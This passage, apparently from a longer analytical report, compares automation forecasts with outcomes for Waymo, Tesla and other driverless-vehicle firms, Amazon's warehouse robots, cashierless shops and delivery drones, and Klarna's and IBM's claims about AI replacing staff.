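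Musk made more promises in 2025. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, that June, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. In July Musk said that Tesla would "probably" offer driverless rides to half the US population by the end of the year. Half the country is about 170 million people and Greater Austin has about 2.5 million, so Tesla reached under 2% of that number, even if rides with an employee in the car count as driverless. In October Musk said the Austin fleet would grow to 500 cars that year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that the original fleet was 30 cars and that by November Musk spoke only of doubling it. Doubling it would have achieved 6% of the promised increase. Musk had also named six more cities for 2025, but Tesla had no driverless cars in any of them at the end of the year.

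Aurora postponed its driverless truck launch from 2023 to the end of 2024, then to April 2025, and met the last date with a single truck running between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab because the truck's manufacturer asked for one.

Companies exceeded two of the plans in the table, both made by operators that already ran driverless taxis. Pony.ai, a Chinese company, had roughly 300 when it was working toward 1,000. Brooks listed the five cities that Waymo had promised for 2026 as Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and Waymo was operating in all of them by September.

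### Why demonstrations misled people

In December 2021 a truck from TuSimple, an American rival of Aurora, drove 80 miles through Arizona at night with nobody on board. Two years later TuSimple was closing its American business. One successful drive is weak evidence that a system is ready for deployment, because most drives are uneventful.

If a car meets a situation it can't handle once every 1,000 miles, a 20-mile demonstration will go smoothly 98% of the time (0.999^20). A fleet that drives 6 million miles a week will meet about 6,000 such situations each week.

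Proving that a car is safe takes a huge distance. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked out in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were safer than people. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly that dangerous, the chance of their covering n miles without a death would be e^(−rn), where r is the death rate per mile. For that chance to fall to 5%, the usual standard of proof, the cars need:

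n = 3 / r = about 275 million miles

In mid-2018 Waymo's cars were driving about 25,000 miles a day on public roads, and at that rate 275 million miles would take 30 years. By late November 2026 they were driving about 6 million miles a week, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch, and the same distance would take 46 weeks. Companies can collect evidence sooner from less serious crashes, which are much more common than deaths, and Waymo didn't wait for 275 million miles before it removed its drivers. Still, a company can look stuck for years and then move quickly, because a small fleet gathers evidence slowly and the company needs that evidence to expand the fleet.

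Rare situations still cause problems for driverless taxis at today's scale. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends staff a request to confirm first. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

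Freeway construction zones have been harder to handle. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into closed lanes. Some had gone past signs that closed the ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software change and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure south of San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Popa (2026), *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo had had about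 14 weeks of public driving to discover that its earlier fix was inadequate.

Each new city also takes separate work. Waymo first sends cars with human drivers to collect data, then opens to selected riders and finally to everyone. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa reached the last stage on 14 October 2026, in some cases months after the first rides, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Musk's plan to turn a million cars into taxis with one software update did not include these steps.

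### The people behind the cars

Driverless taxis still need staff. According to figures from California's regulator, reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times from July to September 2026. That averages one case every 49 seconds, or about 4 for every 100 rides.

California's figures suggest that Waymo's cars need remote help only about once every 200 miles, though the regulator counts stops and so may miss questions that staff answer while a car is moving. Brooks wrote in January that driverless taxis are believed to call for help every few miles. That was true of Cruise, whose staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to the New York Times in 2023. Waymo's rate did not improve between the spring and summer of 2026. If it stays flat, Waymo will need twice as much remote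 help when it drives twice as far.

Other people look after the cars on the street. Brooks describes an app that Waymo uses to pay gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

### How Cruise ended

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Few people would have thought to test for a person trapped under the car.

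California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Cruise's programme closed after an accident, and the company's handling of that accident did much of the damage. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into work zones, and the company lost access to freeways but kept operating on city streets. The owners' willingness to keep funding the programmes also mattered. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet can absorb that loss, while GM, which owned Cruise, also had a car business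 to fund.

### From almost nothing to half a million rides a week

The authorities had ordered only Cruise's taxis off the streets, but in January 2024 the sceptics of driverless taxis seemed to have won. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described them as "ultimately validated" by the order.

Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public in October 2020. It was giving about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, and reached 250,000 in April 2025, 400,000 in February 2026 and 500,000 in March 2026. Weekly rides grew fiftyfold in less than three years, doubling every six months on average.

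Growth has slowed since then. Waymo's public figure in November 2026 was still "more than half a million" rides a week. FutureSearch thinks the true number is between 550,000 and 700,000, mainly because Waymo's driverless miles have risen by about half since the spring. Hubbard's figures for California point to the lower end of that range. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, only 8% more than at its April peak. From July to September, 47.9% of its miles there carried no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter, so total miles grew faster than miles with passengers.

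Waymo's fleet is also concentrated in a few of its 15 cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in Denver and San Antonio. A count of cities, like a yes-or-no adoption survey, doesn't measure the extent of deployment.

The largest Chinese operators grew over the same period. Baidu's driverless taxis reached 250,000 rides a week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo provided that April. By then, Baidu said its service covered 22 cities, some of them outside China.

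Tesla's driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's but growing fast. Its cars had covered 380,000 miles without a safety monitor by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. The whole Austin fleet didn't appear to be running without monitors until August, as Bonk (2026) noted in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, a distance Waymo covers in less than two weeks. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla didn't say whether this included miles with a monitor on board.

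Tesla's fleet count depends heavily on whether it includes every registered car or only those in service. Texas requires companies to register driverless vehicles, and on 17 November Tesla had 1,507 registered and Waymo had 1,321, according to 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), which cautions that a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. By the end of the month Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, but riders had spotted only 518 of them, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). Riders will have missed some, so the number in service is probably between those two figures. Counting every registered Tesla gives about 1,840 cars, or 0.2% of the million that Musk promised for 2020.

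### The promises for 2026 and 2027

Waymo's newest goals are closer to reality than those of 2018, but it will probably miss them. It has aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. FutureSearch's central estimate for the figure that Alphabet will report early in 2027 is 650,000. Measured from February's 400,000, the ratio would be:

(650,000 − 400,000) / (1,000,000 − 400,000) = 42%

Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites a Semafor report, based on people familiar with the plans, that Waymo also plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The November recalls imply that Waymo had completed 12% of the first increase with about six weeks left.

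Waymo's city target shows how a plan can sound more definite when others repeat it. In February Waymo (2026) wrote that it was "laying the groundwork" for service in more than 20 additional cities in 2026, which it could do without opening in any of them. Hong describes the plan as an expansion into more than 20 cities during the year. Waymo went from six metropolitan areas to 15 cities by the end of October, so on Hong's reading it had achieved at most 45% of the increase with two months left.

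### Rodney Brooks's forecasts

Brooks, who has worked on robots since the 1970s and founded companies that sell them, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every January since. Brooks (2022) recalled in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that one of his aims was to counter fears of the time, such as the belief that truck driving jobs were about to disappear.

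Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives were making about self-driving cars in 2017. By the start of 2026, 18 had reached their target dates, and by his account none had come true. Brooks chose the 20 as examples of hype and judges them strictly, so the result isn't a base rate for the whole industry. For example, he doesn't accept that Waymo's taxis are driverless in the sense people meant in 2017, because staff help them remotely.

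Brooks's own forecasts were much more accurate than the executives', though he made mistakes in both directions. He predicted that a driverless taxi service letting riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points would arrive in a major American city no earlier than 2032. He now concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service, which he uses, looks and feels like that, about eight years before that date. Enthusiasts called him a pessimist for predicting that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, but the share in 2025 was under 8.5%, and he says he was far too optimistic.

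His January 2026 comments are already out of date. He wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and was years away from deploying a car without a steering wheel, but Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, started carrying passengers in Austin that September. He expected Waymo to finish the year in 10 American cities, but it was in 15 by the end of October. He also noted that Waymo had made no promises about places with heavy snow, but by September it was operating in Denver.

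Most of Brooks's predictions give a date before which something won't happen, so they fail only if it happens earlier. Such predictions do well when a technology keeps arriving late, but badly once it starts spreading quickly. His prediction that driverless taxis won't reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028 still looks likely to hold, because Waymo would have to add 35 cities in 14 months and lists 15 as coming next.

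### How far to discount the next promise

Someone who dismissed every driverless car promise in 2018 would have forecast more accurately than Ford, GM, Tesla and the British government for at least five years, but would have been badly wrong about San Francisco or Phoenix by 2026. This matters for long-term decisions, such as a 30-year-old borrowing money to buy a taxi.

Companies made confident announcements throughout, so the announcements alone couldn't be used to predict when the change would come. The number of paid driverless rides was a much better guide. In 2019 none of the American companies in the table sold them to the public. By the middle of 2023 Waymo was selling thousands a week, and its later figures showed the number doubling.

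Extrapolating the growth also fails eventually. In March 2026, assuming that Waymo's rides would keep doubling every six months gave a forecast of about 1.25 million a week by November, roughly twice the likely number. The IFR made the same mistake after the robot boom of 2021.

### Taxi and truck drivers

The effect on drivers' jobs is poorly measured. Most of the drivers who compete with Waymo work for themselves through Uber or Lyft, so lost work appears as longer waits between passengers or lower pay, and nobody announces a layoff. Waymo's rides do allow a rough upper limit. If a full-time driver completes two trips an hour for 40 hours, Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California are the work of:

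357,000 / 80 = about 4,500 full-time drivers

The true loss is probably smaller, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. California politicians put the number of ride-hailing drivers in the state at about 800,000 in 2025, most of them part-time. The loss would be hard to notice across the whole state, but Waymo's cars are concentrated in the San Francisco area and Los Angeles, where full-time drivers could notice it. Some of the work has also moved to remote staff, cleaners and mechanics. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 workers supporting each car, though a service that needs that many workers saves little labour.

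Too few driverless trucks have been deployed to measure much effect on truck drivers. The United States had about two million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, the year before Aurora sent out its first driverless truck. By then, among other companies developing driverless trucks, TuSimple had left the country, Embark had shut down, and Waymo had set aside its truck programme in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

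## Amazon's warehouse robots, cashierless shops and delivery drones

Amazon runs more than a million robots in its warehouses, has closed all its cashierless shops, and delivers roughly one in 10,000 of its American packages by drone. The same company ran all three projects with the same money and many of the same executives, so the differences in outcome come mostly from the tasks. Amazon's warehouse robots, unlike Waymo's taxis, work away from the public.

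### Bringing the shelf to the worker

In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company whose robots already carried shelves in other retailers' warehouses. Before that, a worker collecting an order walked the aisles to find each item. A Kiva robot is a low wheeled box that drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a workstation. A worker there takes out the item, and the robot carries the shelves away while another brings the next set.

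Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) points out that the robots never had to grip a book or a shampoo bottle. Amazon then designed its own version, Hercules, which lifts about 567 kg. It has half as many parts as the earlier robots and is 20 cm high instead of 30, which leaves more room for stock. In 2017 Amazon put Hercules into six European sites in three months.

Amazon did once give a number and a date in advance. In May 2014 Jeff Bezos, its founder and then chief executive, told shareholders that it would have 10,000 of the robots by the end of the year, up from about 1,000. By December it had more than 15,000, so the realisation ratio was at least:

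(15,000 − 1,000) / (10,000 − 1,000) = 156%

However, Amazon has usually announced robot totals after reaching them. The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025) reported that the company announced its millionth robot in mid-2025. Because totals announced this way aren't forecasts, the million robots are better evidence of warehouse automation than of Amazon's forecasting accuracy. The IFR's stock of industrial robots also excludes most of them because they are wheeled carriers.

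| Date | Robots | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | Not published | 88,000 |
| End of 2014 | 15,000 | 154,000 |
| End of 2021 | 350,000 | 1.61 million |
| End of 2023 | 750,000 | 1.53 million |
| Mid-2025 | 1 million | 1.56 million |

The count of 350,000 robots comes from midian182's *Amazon hits 1 million warehouse robots, nearly matching its human workforce*, and the mid-2025 employee figure comes from The Independent's *Amazon Optimus Prime!*. Amazon's employee totals include office staff but exclude its contractors' delivery drivers.

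Amazon's robots and staff both grew in number until 2021. Staff numbers rose eighteenfold in nine years, so a 2012 prediction that robots would shrink the workforce would have been very wrong. Since 2021 the number of robots has nearly tripled and staff numbers have fallen slightly, while sales have kept growing. Robots are probably part of the reason sales grew without more staff, but Amazon also hired too many people during the pandemic, and some of the extra sales came from cloud computing, which needs few warehouse workers.

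The robots also changed the jobs that remained. A 2025 study in the journal ILR Review found that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than Amazon's traditional ones but 77% more minor injuries from repetitive movement, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026).

### Picking and stowing

In October 2026 Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, said that most of its robots moved things around and that only a few thousand were arms that could grip an item or a package.

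Amazon first used robotic arms to handle packages. Robin, which it began testing in 2021, uses eight suction cups to lift boxes and envelopes off a conveyor. A model trained on earlier attempts chose grips that held 93.73% of the time, compared with 92.28% for the best conventional method. Another arm, Cardinal, loads packages of up to 50 pounds into carts.

Loose products are much harder for robots to handle, as Amazon found with stowing, the job of putting new stock on the shelves. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues built a stowing robot at Amazon, and their paper *Stow* (2025) reports that people did this job more than 14 billion times a year. One warehouse can hold over a million different products. Workers pack them tightly into fabric bins, and elastic bands across the front stop them falling out when the shelves move. A robot has to see past the bands, hold them open and squeeze a new item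 in without damaging anything or knocking it onto the floor.

Hudson and colleagues divided the job among several machines. A person checks each item and puts it on a conveyor, which takes it to a wall of 32 slots beside the robot. When a set of shelves arrives, cameras photograph it, and software estimates how much room the robot could make in each bin by pushing things together, then matches an item to a bin. One machine pulls the bands aside while an arm slides in a thin metal plank to clear a space, and small conveyor belts in the arm's gripper feed the item in. One person can supply three of these robots.

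The robot had stowed more than 500,000 items by May 2025. Amazon's workers stow that many in about 19 minutes.

That comparison makes the robot seem less important than it could become. Its designers aimed for 300 items an hour, more than 20 hours a day, covering 80% of products. At 20 hours a day, each robot would stow about 2.2 million items a year, so the number needed would be:

14 billion × 80% / 2.2 million = about 5,100

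If the robots work as intended, a few thousand of them could do most of Amazon's stowing. At 300 items an hour and 2,000 hours a year, about 23,000 full-time workers could do all of it. The true number must be higher, because people take breaks and wait for shelves, but stowers are still a small part of Amazon's workforce of 1.5 million.

Picking items from the bins has the same difficulties. Amazon's Vulcan arm uses cameras and force sensors to pick from the highest and lowest bins, which people reach by climbing a ladder or bending down. From January to March 2025 it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%), according to Huxiu. But the software had already passed about 19.4% of requests to people because it couldn't plan a way to get the item out. If both figures cover the same requests, Vulcan completed about 73% of them (0.806 × 0.909). After a failure, a robot may have to carry the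 whole set of shelves to another workstation, which reduces the time saved.

Amazon has dropped some of its warehouse robots. In *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*, Greenawalt (2025) announced Blue Jay, a system of several arms working together. Four months later Amazon added a note to the announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay but would keep the underlying technology.

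Amazon plans to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026 and to expand the use of Vulcan in 2027, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). Outsiders will find it hard to check the first plan, because Amazon has said only that it has thousands of arms.

### Three thousand shops that Amazon never promised

Amazon opened its first Go shop to the public in 2018. Customers scanned a phone at the entrance, cameras and shelf sensors recorded what they took, and Amazon charged their accounts when they left.

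That September, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Amazon was considering a plan for up to 3,000 of these shops by 2021. Amazon had promised nothing, so it would be unfair to count the number against the company, and people repeating it could easily drop "considering" and "up to". But many people read and believed the forecast, and it was very inaccurate. Amazon had four Go shops at the time and only a couple of dozen at the end of 2021, so the realisation ratio is under 1%.

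*Amazon, the killer of bookstores* (Soper, 2022) reported that Amazon closed its bookshops in March 2022 and said it would "focus more" on Go and its other grocery shops. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it was closing all 15 remaining Go shops and all 57 Amazon Fresh supermarkets, according to Newser's *Amazon Gives Up on Its Go, Fresh Stores* (2026). Even if all 72 shops had been cashierless and open in 2021, the ratio of actual to planned shops would have been only 2%.

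Amazon said it hadn't found the "right economic model" for large-scale expansion, according to The Independent's *Goodbye Amazon Fresh and Go* (2026). That is easy to believe. A small shop with one till open 16 hours a day needs about three full-time cashiers, who might cost $120,000 a year. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that the hardware in the first Go shop cost more than $1 million. The saved wages would have taken over eight years to pay for that hardware, without counting repairs or the people who helped the checkout system. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that staff had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, which Amazon disputed.

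Chain Drug Review notes that the technology has outlasted the shops. Amazon sells it to other businesses, including sports stadiums, where owners lose sales when queues are long. Saving customers' time there may be worth more than saving a cashier's wages.

### Delivery by drone

Bezos presented Amazon's delivery drones on the American television programme 60 Minutes in December 2013 and said he thought deliveries were possible in four or five years. Fortune (2026) says he predicted that deliveries could arrive within four to five years, which makes that the latest date. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*, says he estimated that they were at least four or five years away, which makes it the earliest. Both are stronger forecasts than the one Bezos made.

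Amazon flew a few trial deliveries in England in 2016 but did not start regular drone service until December 2022, in two American towns. That was four years after the end of the five-year period Bezos gave in his 2013 forecast. The forecast was fairly good for something so difficult, if "delivery" means any regular service at all.

In January 2023, Amazon projected 10,000 drone deliveries by the end of the year. By February it had served fewer than 10 households, and in May it admitted that it had adjusted the goal, according to a Verge article on the site techyes.

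Amazon's long-term goal is for drones to deliver 500 million packages a year by the end of the decade. That equals about 6% of the packages it delivered in 2022, according to Daily Hive's *Amazon to use drones to deliver 500 million packages annually by 2030*. Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive, was less precise in his April 2026 letter to shareholders, which Fortune quotes. He wrote that Amazon's drone service, Prime Air, "expects to deliver half a billion packages by the end of this decade", which could mean 500 million in one year or in total.

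It makes little difference. In March 2026 David Carbon, who runs Prime Air, told staff that it would make 1 million deliveries that year, according to a recording that CNBC obtained and Drecksler (2026) describes. To go from 1 million in 2026 to 500 million in 2030, deliveries would have to multiply each year by:

500^(1/4) = 4.7

Delivering a total of 500 million packages would require volume to grow about 4.4-fold a year, because most of the packages would come in the last year. Waymo's rides grew about fourfold a year at their fastest, then slowed.

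By August 2026 Amazon had delivered "hundreds of thousands" of packages by drone that year, compared with nearly 20 million a day by all methods in the United States. Fortune reported that the drones can't fly beyond about seven miles and operate mostly in suburbs, where there are fewer tall buildings. They carry no more than five pounds, but over 60% of the items customers buy most often are within that limit.

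The number of launch sites will probably limit growth too. FreightWaves' *Amazon to scale up drone delivery in 2026, CEO says* reports that Amazon has more than 85 same-day warehouses that can serve as launch sites. To deliver 500 million packages a year from 85 sites, each would have to send out about 16,000 a day, or one every four seconds for 16 hours. In August, 11 American sites together delivered thousands of packages a day.

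Amazon's nearer target is to serve nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of 2026. Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, calls this a sixfold increase. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air targets 500 US towns by end of 2026*, stresses that the number counts towns, not launch sites. A sixfold increase implies that the 11 sites reached about 80 towns in August. At the same number of towns per site, Amazon would need about 65 sites, or more than 50 new ones in just over four months. It could also reach 500 by choosing places where one site covers many small towns, but that would be weak evidence of how many packages the drones deliver.

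### Why the shelf robots spread

In its warehouses, Amazon designed the shelves, marked out the floor for the robots and kept people out of the area where they drive. It could change the building when something didn't work. Unlike delivery drones, the robots needed no licence from an aviation regulator and no customers willing to try them. Drones also fly over places that Amazon doesn't control. Two hit a crane in Arizona, another snapped an internet cable in Texas, and a fourth crashed into a garden in England.

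Control of the building isn't enough, though, as GM found at Hamtramck, where it filled a new plant with robots all at once, many of them doing jobs that robots hadn't done reliably before. Amazon bought a system that other retailers already used, and its robots had the simple job of moving shelves, which are the same shape whatever is on them. Amazon could also convert one warehouse at a time, so a bad installation would delay only that building.

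Amazon's experience with robotic arms fits this explanation. The arms work in the same buildings as its other robots, under the same management, but they have to handle the products directly, and Amazon has thousands of them rather than a million.

### Jobs cut and hires avoided

In October 2025 the New York Times reported that, according to internal Amazon documents, the company's automation team expected it to avoid more than 160,000 US hires by 2027. Amazon's US workforce had more than tripled since 2018, to almost 1.2 million. Executives had also told the board they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to that workforce, which would mean avoiding more than 600,000 hires. *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* reproduces this part of the article.

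The half a million jobs in that headline are hires Amazon planned to avoid, though a reader could think it planned to dismiss that many people. Job cuts can be counted because the jobs existed. Avoided hires are the difference between a company's actual staff and the staff it would have had without the robots, which can only be estimated using assumptions.

The figure of 600,000 avoided hires implies that Amazon would otherwise need 1.8 million American workers in 2033, or 50% more staff to sell twice as many products. If sales grew by only 50% and the need for staff again grew half as fast, Amazon would need 1.5 million workers. Keeping its workforce at 1.2 million would then avoid only 300,000 hires, even though the robots and the workforce could be the same in both cases.

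The 2027 figure of 160,000 avoided hires also looks high. Amazon plans to copy the design of its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, which needs about 25% fewer staff, in roughly 40 buildings, according to Particle.news' *Leaked Documents Outline Amazon Push to Automate 75% of Operations*. If each building would otherwise employ 3,000 people, the 40 copies would avoid 30,000 hires, less than a fifth of the total. The rest would have to come from deeper staffing cuts or from other buildings. Shreveport also needs 30% more maintenance and engineering staff, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*, but they are a small part of a warehouse's workforce.

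Amazon called the documents incomplete and pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 seasonal workers. The first point is fair, since the figures come from one team's internal modelling and aren't a company-wide directive, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Explores Robotics Path That May Sideline 600,000 Jobs* notes. The hiring plan doesn't answer the claim, because most seasonal workers leave after Christmas, and if Amazon's whole workforce turned over every year, it would have to hire 1.2 million people just to stay the same size.

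For the same reason, the record hiring plan reported in *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers* (Hale, 2026) doesn't refute the forecast. Amazon's total workforce was still above 1.5 million in its 2025 annual report, which doesn't confirm the forecast either. A better test will be possible at the end of 2027. The forecast will look plausible if Amazon then has about 1.2 million American employees and ships far more items than in 2025, though it will still be hard to say how much of the difference came from robots.

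### Jassy's smaller corporate workforce

In June 2025 Jassy told staff that he expected AI to reduce Amazon's total corporate (office) workforce over the next few years. He gave no number or exact date, so the message has no realisation ratio.

Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, the same week it announced the end of its Go shops. Together the cuts come to nearly 9% of a corporate workforce of about 350,000. They went in the direction Jassy had predicted, but he said in October that the first round was not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and blamed too many layers of management. If he is right, the cuts are not evidence that AI had taken over the work.

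The corporate workforce may also have shrunk by less than 30,000, because Amazon kept hiring for some office jobs while it cut others. Its annual reports give only a total headcount that includes warehouse workers, and 30,000 people are about 2% of that.

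## Companies that said AI would do the work of office staff

Andy Jassy gave no number in his message to Amazon's office staff, but Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, did. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Klarna's own numbers don't fit well with either of two popular conclusions. Many people took the announcement as proof that AI was replacing office jobs, and when Klarna began promoting its human agents again a year later, many of them took that as proof that the replacement had failed.

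### How Klarna got to 700

Klarna (2024) announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

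The 2.3 million is a count, which Klarna could take from its logs. The 700 is an estimate, and Klarna gave the likely ingredients without showing the calculation. The obvious way to do it is to multiply the conversations by the time a person used to take:

2.3 million × 11 minutes = about 422,000 hours a month

Handling Klarna's chats one at a time, at 11 minutes each, would take about 2,600 agents working 160 hours a month. Klarna claimed only 700, or roughly three minutes of an agent's time per chat, probably because agents chat with several customers at once. If each agent handles three chats at a time, the work takes about 880 agents, and with four it takes about 660. So 700 is a reasonable estimate, but equally reasonable assumptions could have changed it by hundreds.

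It also assumes that all of these conversations would have happened without the assistant. Some customers probably asked it things they wouldn't have waited in a queue to ask.

### Whose jobs were they?

Klarna outsources its customer service, as Fortune (2024) noted, so "the work of 700 agents" does not mean that Klarna dismissed 700 of its own employees. Most of the agents worked for other companies, which could move them to other clients. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's co-founder and chief executive, has said that the number of outsourced agents fell from about 3,000 to about 2,000, but outsiders can't tell how much of the drop the assistant caused.

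The assistant also seems to have taken the easier questions. It handled two-thirds of the chats but did the work of 700 out of 3,000 agents, or 23%. Agents also answer phones and emails, which explains part of the gap. The rest is probably because a dispute over the bill for a parcel that never arrived takes longer to resolve than a question about when a payment is due. A company that cut two-thirds of its agents because AI handled two-thirds of the chats would have had too few left for the remaining work.

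### The hiring freeze

Klarna's own workforce shrank too, and people often run the two changes together. Customer Service Manager's *Klarna Credits AI for Halving Workforce While Boosting Staff Pay* gives 5,527 employees in 2022 and 2,907 in late 2025, a fall of 47%. Fortune (2026) starts from more than 7,000 employees in 2022, which makes the fall about 58%. The difference is mostly a matter of the month. Klarna laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the larger percentage credits AI with cuts that it can't have caused. (The May layoffs also came to about 700 people, and Klarna has said that the match with its later figure means nothing.)

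After that Klarna mostly stopped replacing people who left. In December 2024 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had stopped hiring about a year earlier and had gone from 4,500 employees to 3,500. Reporters soon found dozens of Klarna jobs still being advertised, so the freeze had exceptions. Siemiatkowski puts normal departures at about 20% a year. Two years of that with no hiring would give:

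4,500 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2,880

That is almost exactly the 2,907 that Klarna reported. Any company that stopped hiring and lost a fifth of its staff each year would shrink at this speed, whether or not it used AI. Evidence that AI helped has to come from how much work the smaller staff did. Klarna's revenue rose 108% over the period while its operating costs stayed flat, which is impressive, but a payments company can process many more purchases without hiring many more people.

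In August 2024, when Klarna had about 3,800 employees, Siemiatkowski said that the company spoke "directionally" about 2,000 and didn't want to set a deadline. By the spring of 2026 headcount was down 50% from 2022, according to City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter*. That implies about 2,760 people if the starting level is 5,527, which means Klarna had made about 58% of the reduction from 3,800 to 2,000.

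### Klarna brings people back

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when it reorganised customer service, and that quality had suffered. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a new arrangement in which AI answers simple questions and people provide a "VIP" service. Klarna also began testing a scheme in which agents, some of them recruited from its own customers, log in to work when demand is high, much as Uber drivers do.

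The assistant doesn't appear to have lost any work, although newspapers called this a U-turn. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). CXM compares this with 700 "in the beginning of the year", but Klarna had already claimed 700 in February 2024, so the growth was 22% in 21 months. It is unclear whether the $60 million is the total since launch or a yearly figure. If it is the total, the assistant has saved about $34 million a year, less than the $40 million that Klarna forecast for 2024 alone. If it is yearly, Klarna has beaten its forecast.

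The company's customer service cost per transaction fell by 40% between early 2023 and early 2025, according to Finextra's report on the company's filing. Part of that fall may have come before the assistant launched in January 2024.

The replacement of staff that Klarna announced in February 2024 has largely held up. Its AI assistant still handles the large volume of simple chats it took over, and Klarna employs fewer outsourced agents. But the larger idea that customers would no longer need people at all proved wrong. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had encouraged that idea by having an AI version of himself present the company's results, as Fortune reported in 2024, to show that AI could eventually do every job. He was preparing to list Klarna on the stock market at the time and had good reason to make it sound like a technology company.

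Klarna's latest announcement, made in November 2026 on the day of its third-quarter results, introduced the Klarna AI-assistant, which finds and buys products and books restaurants for customers through WhatsApp and iMessage, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). At that point, it had only a waiting list. The assistant is unrelated to the work of the 853 agents.

### IBM's 7,800 jobs

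In May 2023 Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he expected to slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs such as human resources. About 26,000 people at IBM did work that didn't involve customers, and Krishna said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of that over five years. Bloomberg calculated that this would be 7,800 jobs.

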